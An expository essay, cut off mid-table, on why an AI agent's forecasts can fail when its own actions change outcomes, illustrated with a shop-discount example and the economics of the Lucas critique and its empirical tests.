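# Can an AI agent forecast outcomes that its own actions will change?

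## The question, and four ways acting can spoil a forecast

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions, such as setting a price, picking the next video or ordering stock. To choose sensibly, it has to forecast the result of each action, and it usually learns to do this from records of what happened while a person or an older program was choosing. Once the agent starts to act, outcomes may differ from those in the records. For example, shoppers may get used to a sale, or drivers may read a traffic report and take another road. Economists have long studied whether an agent can forecast well when the outcome depends partly on its own actions, and machine learning researchers took up the question fairly recently.

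The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, gave a pessimistic answer in 1928. He argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changes the outcome it predicted, and he thought this set social events apart from natural ones. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the problem from Morgenstern to the machine-learning research that took it up in 2020. They point out that, until recently, machine-learning theory assumed that a model's predictions don't affect the process that generates the data.

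For many purposes that assumption does no harm. In 1693 the astronomer Edmund Halley used a pastor's records of births and deaths in Breslau to make a life table. From it he could estimate the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year, and calculate a fair price for a life annuity. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, conclude that "prediction requires no physics", since unknown outcomes often follow patterns in past ones. Halley's table did not change when anyone in Breslau died. But the king of England was selling annuities at the time, at a price too low for the young and too high for the old, and he could not have used the table to predict who would buy if he changed the price.

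### Why winning forecasting contests does not settle it

AI systems are now very good at forecasting events they don't influence. In 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The Cup is a seasonal contest open to people and machines. Other comparisons show the two about level. On ForecastBench, an index where a perfect forecaster would score 100 and someone who gave every question a 50% chance would score 50, the best specialised AI forecasters reach 68.8 and the typical "superforecaster", a person with a proven record, reaches 68.9. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives these figures but warns that the people answered a different set of questions, in 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals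 beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too small a margin to distinguish from luck.

The contestants can hardly influence what they are forecasting, though. Metaculus (2026), which runs the Cup, releases new topical questions each week. Harford's example of the kind of event that AI systems forecast in such comparisons is whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia. A program that enters 30% on that question does not make either event more likely. If it is wrong, it was missing information or reasoned badly. A pricing agent, however, can know exactly how customers have behaved and still be wrong, because the prices it sets can change their behavior. A high place in the Cup is therefore good evidence that a system can work out what is going on in the world, but weak evidence about how well it would forecast outcomes that its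 own actions change.

### Policies, logged data and forecasts under an option

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as a central bank's rule for setting interest rates or a shop's rule for setting prices. The choice may be partly random. In the notation of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an agent in situation s draws its action a from π(a | s), the probabilities that the policy π gives to the available actions. The survey also describes a loop in which the agent estimates from data how situations follow one another and what rewards they bring, plans a policy that looks good on those estimates, acts on it, and revises the estimates in light of the result.

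Before its first action, the agent has only logged data, which records the situations, actions and outcomes that occurred while an earlier policy was in force. What the agent can learn from this data depends on the question. "How much will the shop take next week?" calls for a forecast of what will happen, and an observer could answer it partly by guessing which price the shop will choose. "How much would the shop take next week at $10, and how much at $7?" calls for a forecast under each option. An agent needs the second kind of forecast to choose, but nobody can check all of it, because the shop will charge only one price next week.

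Conditional questions fall between ordinary forecasts and forecasts under an option, and are easily mistaken for the latter. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of whether a weak economy in 2027 is more probable given a Democratic win in 2026. The right answer may be yes even if a Democratic win does the economy no harm, because an already bad economy could both help Democrats win and last into 2027. A voter therefore can't learn from the answer what a Democratic win would do to the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, also found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to about a year later, in November 2026, still ranked AI systems behind the top superforecasters.

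There was no good measurement of causal forecasts. The institute plans to use *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, where a researcher can reload a saved game, change exactly one thing and watch what follows, which isn't possible with a shop or an economy.

### A pricing agent that reads its log correctly

A shop sells one item, at a full price of $10 or a discount price of $7. Each week 100 regular customers want one. Of these, 60 buy at once whatever the price. The other 40 are patient. In a full-price week, they wait until the next week if they think a discount then is more likely than not. A discount week also brings in 50 extra buyers.

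The shop's manager has been picking discount weeks by lot, one week in ten, without announcing them. At those odds waiting makes no sense for the patient customers, so all 100 regulars buy every week. The log therefore contains two kinds of week:

- full price: 100 × $10 = $1,000
- discount: (100 + 50) × $7 = $1,050

A pricing agent now takes over and has to forecast average weekly takings under new policies. It uses the obvious formula, f × $1,050 + (1 − f) × $1,000, where f is the share of weeks with a discount. The forecast is $1,025 for a discount every second week (f = 1/2) and $1,050 for a discount every week (f = 1).

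Suppose the shop tries a discount every second week and customers learn the pattern. In a full-price week, the 40 patient customers wait for the next week's discount, so the shop sells 60 items at $10 and takes $600. In the discount week, it sells 100 items to its regulars as usual, the 40 items put off from the week before, and 50 to the extra buyers. That is 190 items at $7, or $1,330. The average is $965 a week, which is $60 below the forecast and $35 below what the shop would take if it never discounted.

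The agent got the number of sales right. It expected 250 items over two weeks, and the shop sells 250. What changed is that 40 of them now go for $7 when they used to go for $10, a loss of $120 every two weeks. Nor did the agent misread the log, in which both averages are correct. Its mistake was to assume that takings depend only on how many weeks are discount weeks, when they also depend on whether customers can see a discount coming. The same formula does well or badly according to the policy the agent applies it to:

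| Policy | Forecast from the log | Average takings once customers know the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Never discount | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One week in ten, by lot | $1,005 | $1,005 |
| Every tenth week, on a fixed schedule | $1,005 | $993 |
| Every second week | $1,025 | $965 |
| Each week by the toss of a fair coin | $1,025 | $1,025 |
| Every week | $1,050 | $1,050 |

The fixed schedule of every tenth week has as many discounts as the manager's old lottery, but it makes less money than never discounting because the 40 wait in the week before each discount. The coin toss has as many discounts as the alternating pattern but loses nothing, because the 40 wait only when a discount next week is more likely than not, and with a fair coin the chance is exactly half. Discounting every week differs most from the log, yet its forecast is right because nobody gains by waiting when the discount is always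 available. So the difference in the number of discounts between an old policy and a new one is a poor guide to whether a forecast will be right.

### Four causes of failure

The shop example illustrates one of four ways that acting can spoil a forecast. The four need to be distinguished because a remedy for one may not help with another.

**Hidden reasons for past actions.** Whoever chose the logged actions may have had reasons that they didn't record. Suppose a second shop has an identical log, with $1,000 in full-price weeks and $1,050 in discount weeks, but its manager discounted whenever there was a street festival, one week in ten, and never recorded the festivals. A festival brings 50 extra buyers whatever the price, and a discount by itself brings none. An agent that reads this log forecasts $1,050 a week from discounting every week. The shop would actually take 100 × $7 = $700 in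 an ordinary week and $1,050 in a festival week, an average of $735. More data from the same manager would only make the agent more confident in this wrong forecast. Alexander's election example has the same problem, with the earlier state of the economy in place of the festival. The lottery prevented this problem in the first shop because a random draw is unrelated to festivals or anything else that brings in customers.

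**Situations missing from the log.** Even a perfectly random log has few or no examples of some situations. If each week has a one-in-ten chance of a discount, two discount weeks in a row turn up about once in a hundred weeks, and eight in a row about once in a hundred million. The forecast of $1,050 for discounting every week holds in the example because 50 extra buyers are stipulated to appear each time. In a real shop, those buyers might have stocked up by the third week, and the log would have hardly any long runs of discounts to show it. Off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would do from data logged under another, has the same problem. To forecast outcomes in situations the log doesn't cover, an agent needs some further assumption about how the world works. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026), a study of learned models of simulated economies, argues for building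 in economic structure on these grounds, because it can teach a model about regimes "where history never went".

**People respond to the new rule.** This is why the forecast for the alternating discounts failed, and adding a run of alternating prices to the log would not have fixed it. In a long enough lottery, full-price and discount weeks will now and then alternate for a month by chance. The agent could look up that month and find takings of $1,000, $1,050, $1,000 and $1,050, just as it had forecast. Customers that month saw the same prices as they would under the new policy, but they had no reason to expect the next one. Their behaviour depends on the rule they believe in, and the log holds only behaviour under the old rule. The macroeconomist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 against using statistical patterns from the past to choose government policy.

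*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) describes the same sequence for a central bank. People notice that interest rates keep departing from their usual pattern in one direction, revise their beliefs about future policy and change their behavior, and the responses that economists estimated from past data stop holding. The paper cites earlier work by Leeper and Zha, and by Sims and Zha, which argues that the public may be slow to detect a modest change of policy, so the old estimates stay usable in the meantime. In the shop, the forecast is likewise accurate until customers catch on. The alternating discounts bring in $1,025 a week until then, so a two-week trial will confirm the forecast without showing the owner that it later stops holding.

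**Forecasts that move the outcome.** In the shop, the agent's prices affected takings, but its forecast did not. If it had privately forecast $2,000 and discounted in the same weeks, takings would still have averaged $965. A published forecast, however, can change the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how drivers switch to a route that a traffic service predicts will be clear, and fill it. They take the distinction between private predictions, which have no effect on events, and public ones, which can, from the 1950s economists Grunberg and Modigliani. In machine learning, prediction that influences its own target is called performative prediction.

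Their other example, video recommendation, is less clear-cut. A platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. The visitor never sees the prediction, which works through the platform's choice of what to display, so one could equally call this an effect of the policy. It also affects measured accuracy in the opposite direction from the traffic forecast. The traffic forecast may have been right about how clear the road would have been if it had not been published, but it will look wrong. The recommender's predictions will look accurate, although some of the predicted views came from the video's prominent placement.

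## Reduced-form and structural models: Lucas's argument

The failure that economists have studied longest is the one in which people respond to the new rule. They usually discuss it as a choice between two kinds of model. A reduced-form model describes how observed quantities move together, but not the behaviour that produces the pattern. A structural model consists of parts that its builder expects to stay the same when the policy changes, such as an equation for what buyers do at each price. Anything that does stay the same under a stated set of policy changes is called policy-invariant for that set.

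### A market with a new tax

Suppose that buyers of coffee want Z − 4P thousand bags a week at a price of P dollars, where Z stands for household income and varies from week to week. Growers supply 2P thousand bags. The price settles where the two amounts match:

- price: P = Z/6
- sales: Q = Z/3

These two equations are the reduced form of the market. They express what the market determines (price and sales) in terms of what comes from outside it (income), and they forecast well. If Z rises from 120 to 132, the price goes from $20 to $22 and sales go from 40,000 bags to 44,000.

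The government now adds a 50% tax, the first ever on coffee. Buyers pay 1.5P for each bag, so they want Z − 6P, and the market settles at P = Z/8 and Q = Z/4. With Z at 120, growers receive $15 a bag, buyers pay $22.50 and sales fall to 30,000 bags. Both reduced-form equations have changed, although buyers and growers respond to the price they face as before. An economist who knew the demand and supply equations could have forecast this by putting the tax into the demand equation and solving again, but the reduced form alone would not have been enough, because the records contain no week with a tax.

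Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, credits Jacob Marschak with the clearest statement of this case for structural models, in 1953. Marschak belonged to the Cowles Commission, an American research group that developed the ideas of structure and policy-invariance. He was concerned with policies that nobody had tried. If a government has levied the same tax before, its economists can look up what happened and don't need a structural model. Heckman points out that even correct equations are not enough to forecast the effect of an untried policy. The coffee forecast also assumes that buyers respond to a price rise caused by a tax as they would to any other price rise. If a new policy resembles nothing that has varied before, no econometric model can forecast its effect.

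### Why a reliable pattern can fail

The idea is older than Marschak's paper. In 1938 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch circulated a memorandum on statistical and theoretical relations. Trygve Haavelmo, who was Frisch's student and assistant (Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer, *Ragnar Frisch and the Probability Approach*), took the term "autonomy" from it in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws* (1944). A relation between economic quantities is highly autonomous if it would still hold under many different changes in the rest of the economy.

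Haavelmo gives the example of a car. Someone who tests it on a flat, dry road can find a very accurate relation between the position of the accelerator and the car's top speed. That may be all a driver needs, but the relation can break down if any working part of the car changes, even though the laws of friction and thermodynamics it depends on still hold.

Another of Haavelmo's examples uses the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell's theory, in which prices rise when banks lend more than people save, and an interest rate above a certain "normal" level makes prices fall. Suppose that banks raise the rate whenever lending exceeds saving, to protect their finances, and lower it when saving exceeds lending. Prices and the interest rate then rise and fall together in the records. A government that took this pattern for a law would try to raise prices by raising the rate, but according to the theory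 a high enough rate would lower them. The pattern results partly from how savers and firms behave and partly from the banks' rule, so it disappears if the banks adopt another rule.

A long run of data doesn't remove the danger, because a pattern may have held for decades only because nothing happened that would have broken it. Haavelmo distinguishes a relation's persistence, which depends on the changes that did happen, from its autonomy, which concerns changes that might happen.

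### The argument step by step

By the 1970s governments were using large econometric models to compare policies. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (Chatelain and Ralf, 2020) quotes a description of the US Federal Reserve's model, which had hundreds of equations. The staff assembled its simulations into a "menu" of the results to expect from different policy settings. Chatelain and Ralf believe Lucas overstated the case against this kind of work.

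Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, writes such a model as

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, such as output and prices, x is whatever acts on it from outside, including policy, and ε is a random shock. F is the form of the equations and θ is the set of numbers in them, which economists estimate from past data. A policy is a choice of the path that x will take, for example a tax rate for each of the next ten years. To compare policies, economists simulate the economy under each path and hold θ fixed. Lucas argues that they are not entitled to hold it fixed:

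1. The equations, with the numbers in them, summarise people's decision rules, such as how households save and how firms invest.
2. Those decision rules depend on what people expect of future policy.
3. What people expect depends on the policy actually in force.
4. Therefore a change of policy changes θ.

Some equations in a model don't summarise decisions. The rate at which machines wear out is largely physical, and Lucas accepts that some numbers drift for reasons such as technical change. Where an equation does describe decisions, Lucas assumes that people decide optimally, a stronger assumption than his argument needs. A firm that follows a rule of thumb, and drops the rule once it stops being profitable, will also behave differently under a different policy.

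Expectations matter most for decisions whose results arrive later. Lucas's example is a household that spends a fixed share of what it believes is its lasting income, which it estimates from past income. An economist who watches this household will find that its spending follows a weighted average of present and past income, and will predict it well with an equation based on that average. The government then announces a permanent supplement. The household knows that the extra money will continue, so it immediately raises its spending by the full fixed share of the supplement. The economist's equation treats the supplement like any other rise in income, which might not last. If the household discounts the future by 5% a year and past incomes lose 40% of their weight each year, Lucas's formula gives a forecast of 43% of the true rise in spending in the first year and 66% in the second. The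 error fades in this case, but Lucas shows that it never fades if the supplement grows at a steady rate.

People's expectations can follow the policy in force only if people find out what it is. Lucas adopts the economist John Muth's assumption of "rational expectations", under which the probabilities that people have in mind are the true ones. His point is that an outsider can predict people's response to a policy only when both understand the policy in the same way, and he denies that the assumption implies people can see through any policy instantly. If a government changes course through a series of unexplained decisions, people will notice gradually, and θ will move in a way that nobody can forecast. Leamer (1985) objects that no credible analysis of data can assume settled expectations, though a theory may, because real data include periods when people are still working out what has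 changed. Heckman likewise notes that Lucas compares the economy in two settled states, before and after a change of policy, and leaves out the transition between them.

Lucas therefore replaces the path of x with a rule, x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t)), where λ is the numbers in the rule and η is random departures from it. This is a policy in the same sense as a shop's rule for discounts. The numbers that describe behaviour become a function of the rule, θ(λ), which the economist has to estimate. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* describes a way to do this with existing models, including the Federal Reserve's, by letting expectations respond to the policy under study. Lucas thinks forecasts of a policy's effects are possible only for rules that the public understands, and concludes that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take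 the latter into their confidence".

The four steps don't determine how much θ will change. If the change were always small, economists could ignore it, so the argument's practical importance depends largely on how much θ changes in Lucas's examples.

### The investment tax credit

An investment tax credit lets a firm subtract part of the cost of new equipment from its tax bill. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how much investment such measures produce, including the American credit of 1962. They implicitly assumed that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight recessions wants firms to see it as temporary, so that they buy equipment sooner.

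Take a machine that costs $1, and let c be the credit, as a fraction of that price. Money costs the firm r a year, and a fraction δ of the machine wears out each year. At the end of the year the firm still has 1 − δ of a machine. This is worth only (1 − δ)(1 − c) if a credit is available then, since nobody will pay more for a used machine than for the equivalent amount of a new one. The cost of having the machine for a year, in end-of-year money, is therefore

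(1 + r)(1 − credit now) − (1 − δ)(1 − expected credit next year)

A credit now makes this cost lower, and a credit next year makes it higher. Now suppose that the credit comes and goes at random. If it is available this year, it will be available next year with probability p. If it is not available this year, it will be available next year with probability q. The expected credit next year is then pc in a year with the credit and qc in a year without it. Compared with a world that has no credits at all, the cost of having the machine is

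- lower by (1 + r)c − p(1 − δ)c in a year with the credit
- higher by q(1 − δ)c in a year without it

The difference between the two kinds of year is the sum of these amounts:

c × [1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)]

In Lucas's model the amount of equipment that firms want falls in a straight line as this cost rises, so the extra investment when the credit comes on is proportional to the expression in brackets. Lucas uses r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15. For a $100 machine and a 10% credit, the results are:

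| What firms expect | p | q | Fall in yearly cost when the credit comes on | Compared with a permanent credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never offered, but permanent once offered | 1 | 0 | $2.90 | 1 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | 0 | 1/5 | $13.10 | 4.5 times |
| On and off in alternate years | 0 | 1 | $19.90 | 6.9 times |

With a permanent credit, the firm saves $10 today, worth $11.40 at the end of the year. But the 85% of the machine that remains will then be worth $8.50 less, because new machines will still be cheap. The net gain is $2.90. If the credit is about to disappear, the firm keeps the whole $11.40. In the alternating case, the firm also has a reason not to buy in the year before the credit, because a new machine would lose $8.50 in value as soon as the credit arrived. Much of the large effect therefore comes from firms changing when they buy.

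Lucas thinks 4.5 is more realistic than 6.9 but probably still somewhat too high, because the calculation assumes that firms adjust their equipment fully within a year. The figures also compare years with and without the credit under one known rule, so they don't measure the effect of adopting the rule in a country that never had a credit. Lucas also couldn't say what the 1962 credit had actually done, because it was new and there was no way to know what firms expected of it.

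Lucas's calculation makes the government's tool look stronger than the standard forecast did, so the critique is not in itself an argument that policy has no effect. The ratios in the calculation depend only on r, δ, p and q, because the tax rate and the demand for the firms' products affect every case equally and cancel out. This illustrates what Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, calls Marschak's Maxim, the principle that to answer many policy questions, an economist needs only certain combinations of the structural numbers, which may be much easier to find than the full model.

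### Inflation and output

The Phillips curve is a pattern in which unemployment is low when inflation is high. Most major econometric models of the time implied that a government could use it to lower unemployment permanently by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas constructs a model economy, with output in place of unemployment, in which the pattern exists but this policy fails.

Each producer sells in a separate market and sees only the price there. A rise in this price may mean that demand for the product has gone up, in which case it pays to produce more. It may also be part of a general rise in prices, in which case producing more gains nothing. The producer can't tell which, and splits the difference according to experience. If the variance of prices between markets is τ² and the variance of the general price level around its expected value is σ², the producer treats a share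 τ²/(σ² + τ²) of any unexpected rise as a change in demand. Averaged over all markets, this gives

output above trend = β × τ²/(σ² + τ²) × (inflation − expected inflation)

where β measures how strongly producers respond when they think their own price has risen relative to others.

Let β be 1 and the two variances equal, so that one extra point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a point. If inflation has averaged 2% for years and people expect 2%, then a year of 3% inflation has output 0.5% above trend and a year of 1% has it 0.5% below. An economist who fits a line to these years will find

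output above trend = 0.5 × inflation − 1

The line fits well, and adding past inflation rates doesn't improve it. It implies that average inflation of 6% would keep output 2% above trend permanently. In the first year of such a policy, while people still expect 2% inflation, output does rise by 2%. Once they expect 6%, output returns to trend and stays there, and the line that fits the new data is 0.5 × inflation − 3. If the new policy also makes inflation more erratic, so that σ² becomes three times τ², producers attribute only a quarter of a surprise to demand. The slope of the line then falls by half, so an inflation surprise raises output half as much as before.

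Economists had tested for a permanent trade-off by relating output to present and past inflation and adding up the coefficients, which seems to allow for delays. They took a total of zero to mean no lasting effect, and the totals they found were not zero. Lucas shows that this test would give the wrong answer in the invented economy too. Suppose that half of any rise in inflation tends to carry over into the next year, and that people know this. The coefficient on this year's inflation is 0.5 and the coefficient on last year's is −0.25, so the total is 0.25, even though a permanent rise in inflation brings no lasting gain in output.

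### Good forecasts from a model that cannot compare policies

If θ were fixed, accurate short-term forecasts would be evidence that a model was also reliable for judging policies, because both uses would depend on the same correct numbers. Lucas grants that the forecasts were good and improving, but says this is no evidence for the models' policy advice. Forecasters' own methods suggested to him that even they did not treat θ as fixed. They seldom checked their models against the annual data from 1929 to 1946, although more data should always help to estimate a fixed number. They also kept re-estimating their equations, and when an equation had predicted too high for several periods in a row, they lowered its constant by the average error. With these adjustments, forecasters using the Wharton model, a leading one at the time, did better than its published equations would have done alone.

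Lucas describes this practice with a model by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott, in which θ takes a small random step each period. A forecaster who gives most weight to recent data can follow θ closely and will usually be right about the next quarter. But the steps add up, so uncertainty about θ grows without limit the further ahead one forecasts. If each step has a standard deviation of 0.05, the uncertainty is 0.05 one quarter ahead and 0.5 a hundred quarters ahead. A forecaster can therefore make small errors in the short run while knowing nothing about the long run.

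The same thing can happen in the inflation example if the forecaster re-estimates the line every year, as machine-learning teams retrain a deployed model on fresh data. A few years after the change of policy, the forecaster has the new line, 0.5 × inflation − 3, and forecasts each year's output well. But if asked about a policy of 10% inflation, the forecaster will again predict output 2% above trend, and will again be wrong once people adjust. Refitting corrects the forecast for the current policy, but every comparison with another policy still contains the same mistake.

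Lucas admits that the refitting proves little by itself, since forecasters might have been approaching a stable set of equations. His argument about expectations makes that unlikely. It also gives reason to doubt that θ will change slowly enough for policy advice to hold for a few quarters. For example, if a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, households will hardly cut their spending, so the share of after-tax income that they spend jumps at once.

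### Invariant to which changes?

In the older sense of the word, whether a model is structural depends on which interventions are considered. Heckman (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, follows the economist Leonid Hurwicz's 1962 definition, under which numbers are structural if they are invariant to a class of interventions, though not necessarily to all. This definition does not depend on the form of the equations or the method of estimation. Haavelmo (2015), in *Structural Models and Econometrics*, a paper given in 1954 and published posthumously, similarly holds that a structural relation is any relation that is valid under specified conditions. Heckman wrote in 2010 that economists had since come to use the word for models that make economic behaviour explicit. A model can be structural in this newer sense and still have numbers that change with the policy.

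The demand equation for coffee is invariant to a lasting tax if buyers respond to price alone. It would change under a tax announced for next month only, because people would stock up beforehand. Lucas's own examples have similar limits. He expects the variation of prices between markets, τ², to stay the same when the government changes its policy on total demand, but price controls would change it.

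A relation can be policy-invariant without coming from a theory of behaviour. In a discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Haavelmo suggested that an underlying number may carry over from an old regime to a new one, rather than the average value of one observed quantity given another. The statistician Herman Wold replied that cases where such an average also carries over are easy to find. In the coffee market records, sales are always twice the price that growers receive. Anyone could find this pattern without a theory, and it continues to hold after the tax. The relation between income and price looks just as regular, but it does not hold after the tax.

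Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, writes that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed Lucas's remedy to be vulnerable to the logic of his own critique. The tax credit example suggests why. Firms in the example treat the probabilities p and q as fixed, but an economist compares different values because the government might change them. Firms that knew this would allow for it when they invest, so their behaviour under today's rule would depend partly on how governments choose rules.

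Data can only partly settle which demand equation is right. Suppose coffee buyers really want Z/2 − P thousand bags rather than Z − 4P. Without a tax, this also gives P = Z/6 and Q = Z/3, so it fits every week in the records equally well. But with the 50% tax and Z at 120, sales would fall to about 34,300 bags instead of 30,000. More weeks of the same kind would never show which equation is right. A drought would help because it changes what growers supply, which reveals how buyers respond to a higher price if the drought doesn't also affect demand. According to Heckman, no data can test an assumption like this when it is only just enough to identify the equation. A second source of variation, such as the cost of shipping, allows a partial check. If droughts and shipping costs imply different responses by buyers, at least one of the assumptions is wrong. If they agree, the economist has good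 grounds for forecasting the effect of price rises from those causes, but still has to assume that buyers will respond to a tax the same way.

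## When reduced-form evidence is enough: tests of the critique and replies to it

Lucas's argument leaves open how much past patterns will change when policy does. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, treat this as an empirical question. They point out that a reduced-form model could stay accurate after a policy change because the change was modest, or because people form expectations from past values by a fixed formula. A structural model could stop being accurate because its builder was wrong about what people want or how they form expectations.

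### Tests on American data

In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, changed the way it set interest rates. Estrella and Fuhrer fitted an interest-rate equation to data from before the change, and its typical error more than doubled afterwards, from 0.77 to 1.85 percentage points. They then tested whether the equations for inflation and output had changed too, using quarterly data from 1966 to 1997.

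In their backward-looking model, inflation and output depend on their own past values, on each other and on past interest rates. Lucas had warned against such models. In their forward-looking model, inflation and output each depend on what people expect them to be next quarter. Economists had derived these equations from assumptions about how people and firms optimise, which should help the equations remain valid when policy changes. A second version of the forward-looking model lets shocks last for several quarters.

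For each model, they compared the fit of a single set of coefficients with the fit of separate sets before and after the changes at the Federal Reserve. The table gives the probability of a difference in fit at least as large as the one they found if the coefficients had stayed the same, so a low number is evidence of a break.

| Model | One break, in 1979 | Breaks in 1979, 1982 and 1987 |
|---|---|---|
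| Backward-looking | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Forward-looking | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Forward-looking, lasting shocks | 0.0015 | 0.013 |

So the models that should have withstood a change of policy broke down, and the model that Lucas's argument condemns showed no clear break.

The backward-looking model did less well in other tests. When Estrella and Fuhrer estimated the break date from the data, they found a break in that model too, in 1983 (p = 0.019). They conclude that none of the models can be considered stable over the whole period. The simple forward-looking model failed entirely because of its constants, that is, the average levels of inflation and output. But that model fitted the data so badly that a change in its other coefficients would have been hard to detect.

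### Why a real change may leave no trace

A backward-looking model might look stable even if Lucas was right about how people behave. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, tested this by simulating economies in which people look ahead and know the central bank's rule. The rule changed halfway through each simulation, by about as much as economists think the Federal Reserve's rule did. In one case, the bank raised its interest rate by 1.1 points for each point of inflation before the change and by 2.1 points after it. Rudebusch ran 5,000 simulations of 240 quarters each for every combination of economy and rules, then fitted a backward-looking model to the data from each simulation and tested it for a break.

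The coefficients of the backward-looking model do change in these economies. The test has a false alarm rate of 5%, yet it typically found a break only 6% of the time, and never more than 16%. The changes were fairly small. For example, the coefficients on past inflation, which measure how long inflation persists, added up to between 0.72 and 0.90 in one economy, depending on the rule. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, the test found the break in up to 45% of simulations, but most estimates don't support a sensitivity that high.

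Rudebusch concludes that the critique had little practical importance for the policy changes of recent decades. But stability tests on sixty years of simulated data usually failed to detect a change that was known to be there, so finding no break in real data is weak evidence that people ignore the central bank's rule.

The simulations also leave out the constants. Rudebusch notes that a lower inflation target would shift them, and calls this an obvious case of what Lucas described. In Lucas's inflation example, too, the fitted line failed because its constant fell once people expected higher inflation. We can therefore learn something from the simulations about how strongly a central bank should respond to booms and slumps, but nothing about whether it can raise output through permanently higher inflation.

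In other simulations, Jesper Lindé reported in 2001 that equations fitted to simulated data did shift significantly when policy changed. Rudebusch objects that the type of economy Lindé simulated reproduces actual business cycles poorly. Lindé also argued that a common test of the critique has little power in small samples, so it often misses real changes. Farmer (2002), in *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?*, mentions this argument but takes the test's results at face value.

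The best-known of these results comes from Carlo Favero and David Hendry. They found in 1992 that the rule behind the British money supply had changed, but that a single equation for how much money people want to hold fitted the whole period. They inferred that people did not have rational expectations. Farmer replies that people could have had them all along, and illustrates this with a model in which the price level p depends on the money supply m and on the price level that people expect next:

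- p(t) = α × expected p(t+1) + β × m(t)
- m(t) = μ × m(t−1) + a random shock

The policy is μ. If only one path of prices is consistent with rational expectations, the price level is β/(1 − αμ) times the money supply, so the pattern depends on the policy. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, raising μ from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the multiple from 1.33 to 1.82. But if α is greater than 1, many paths are consistent with rational expectations, and on each of them

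p(t+1) = (p(t) − β × m(t))/α + an unpredictable shock

This equation doesn't contain μ, so it stays the same when the policy changes, even though people's expectations are correct. A drawback of this explanation is that, in Farmer's own example of a single market, many paths are possible only if sellers offer less, or buyers want more, when the price goes up.

A finding of stability thus shows that a relation held roughly through the policy changes in the sample, which Haavelmo called persistence. Whether it will hold through a different change depends on why it held before. Suppose the shop's manager had always chosen discount weeks by lottery but had raised their frequency from one in ten to one in five. Customers would still have had no reason to wait, and the averages would have stayed at $1,000 and $1,050. A pricing agent that tested its log for a break would find none, despite the change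 of policy, but its forecast for alternating discounts would still be $60 a week too high.

### Small departures from the usual policy

Some economists defend relying on past patterns when a policy change is small. Rudebusch traces one version of the argument to Christopher Sims, who wrote in 1982 that the permanent rule changes Lucas described are unrealistic. People know that policy varies and have a range of possible rules in mind. A rule that looks new may be one they had already allowed for, and if so, they have no reason to behave differently.

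In 2003, Eric Leeper and Tao Zha proposed a way to measure whether a departure from the usual policy is modest enough that people would not revise their beliefs about the rule. In the shop, customers would not notice one extra discount among the manager's random ones. But six weeks of alternating prices contain three discounts, and the one-in-ten lottery produces three or more in six weeks only 1.6% of the time, so an attentive customer would soon suspect a new rule.

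*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* contains an example of a policy departure that is clearly too large. The paper calculates which interest rates would best have stabilised American output and inflation in 2006 and 2007 if the Federal Reserve had surprised the public every quarter. Treating the estimates as exact makes the rate rise from 3.98% to 15.2% within two quarters. The authors doubt that such a policy would keep surprising the public.

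The argument from small departures is no help to a shop that wants to alternate its discounts for good.

### Building a new rule from surprises and announcements

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, found a way to forecast the effects of a lasting new rule from data made under the old one. They make two main assumptions:

- People respond to the path that they expect the policy instrument (such as an interest rate) to take, and not to the rule that produces it.
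- Responses are linear, so that a change twice as large has twice the effect, and the effects of separate changes add up.

On these assumptions, a new rule affects people only by changing the path they expect. The right mix of surprises and announcements under the old rule would make them expect the same path, and economists can estimate the effects of both from past data.

Fujiwara and Pagan (2024), in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, criticise the method but provide a simple example of it. Let π be inflation, i the interest rate and ε an oil price shock, all measured as departures from normal:

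- π(t) = 0.99 × expected π(t+1) − i(t) + ε(t) + ε(t−1)
- i(t) = 1.1 × π(t) + v(t) + n(t−1)

The second equation is the central bank's rule, where v is a surprise change in the rate and n is a change that the bank announces one quarter ahead. Suppose that an economist knows neither equation, but has estimated these effects from past data:

| Event | Inflation now | Inflation next quarter | Rate now | Rate next quarter |
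|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Surprise rise of 1 point | −0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Announcement of a 1-point rise next quarter | −0.22 | −0.48 | −0.25 | 0.48 |

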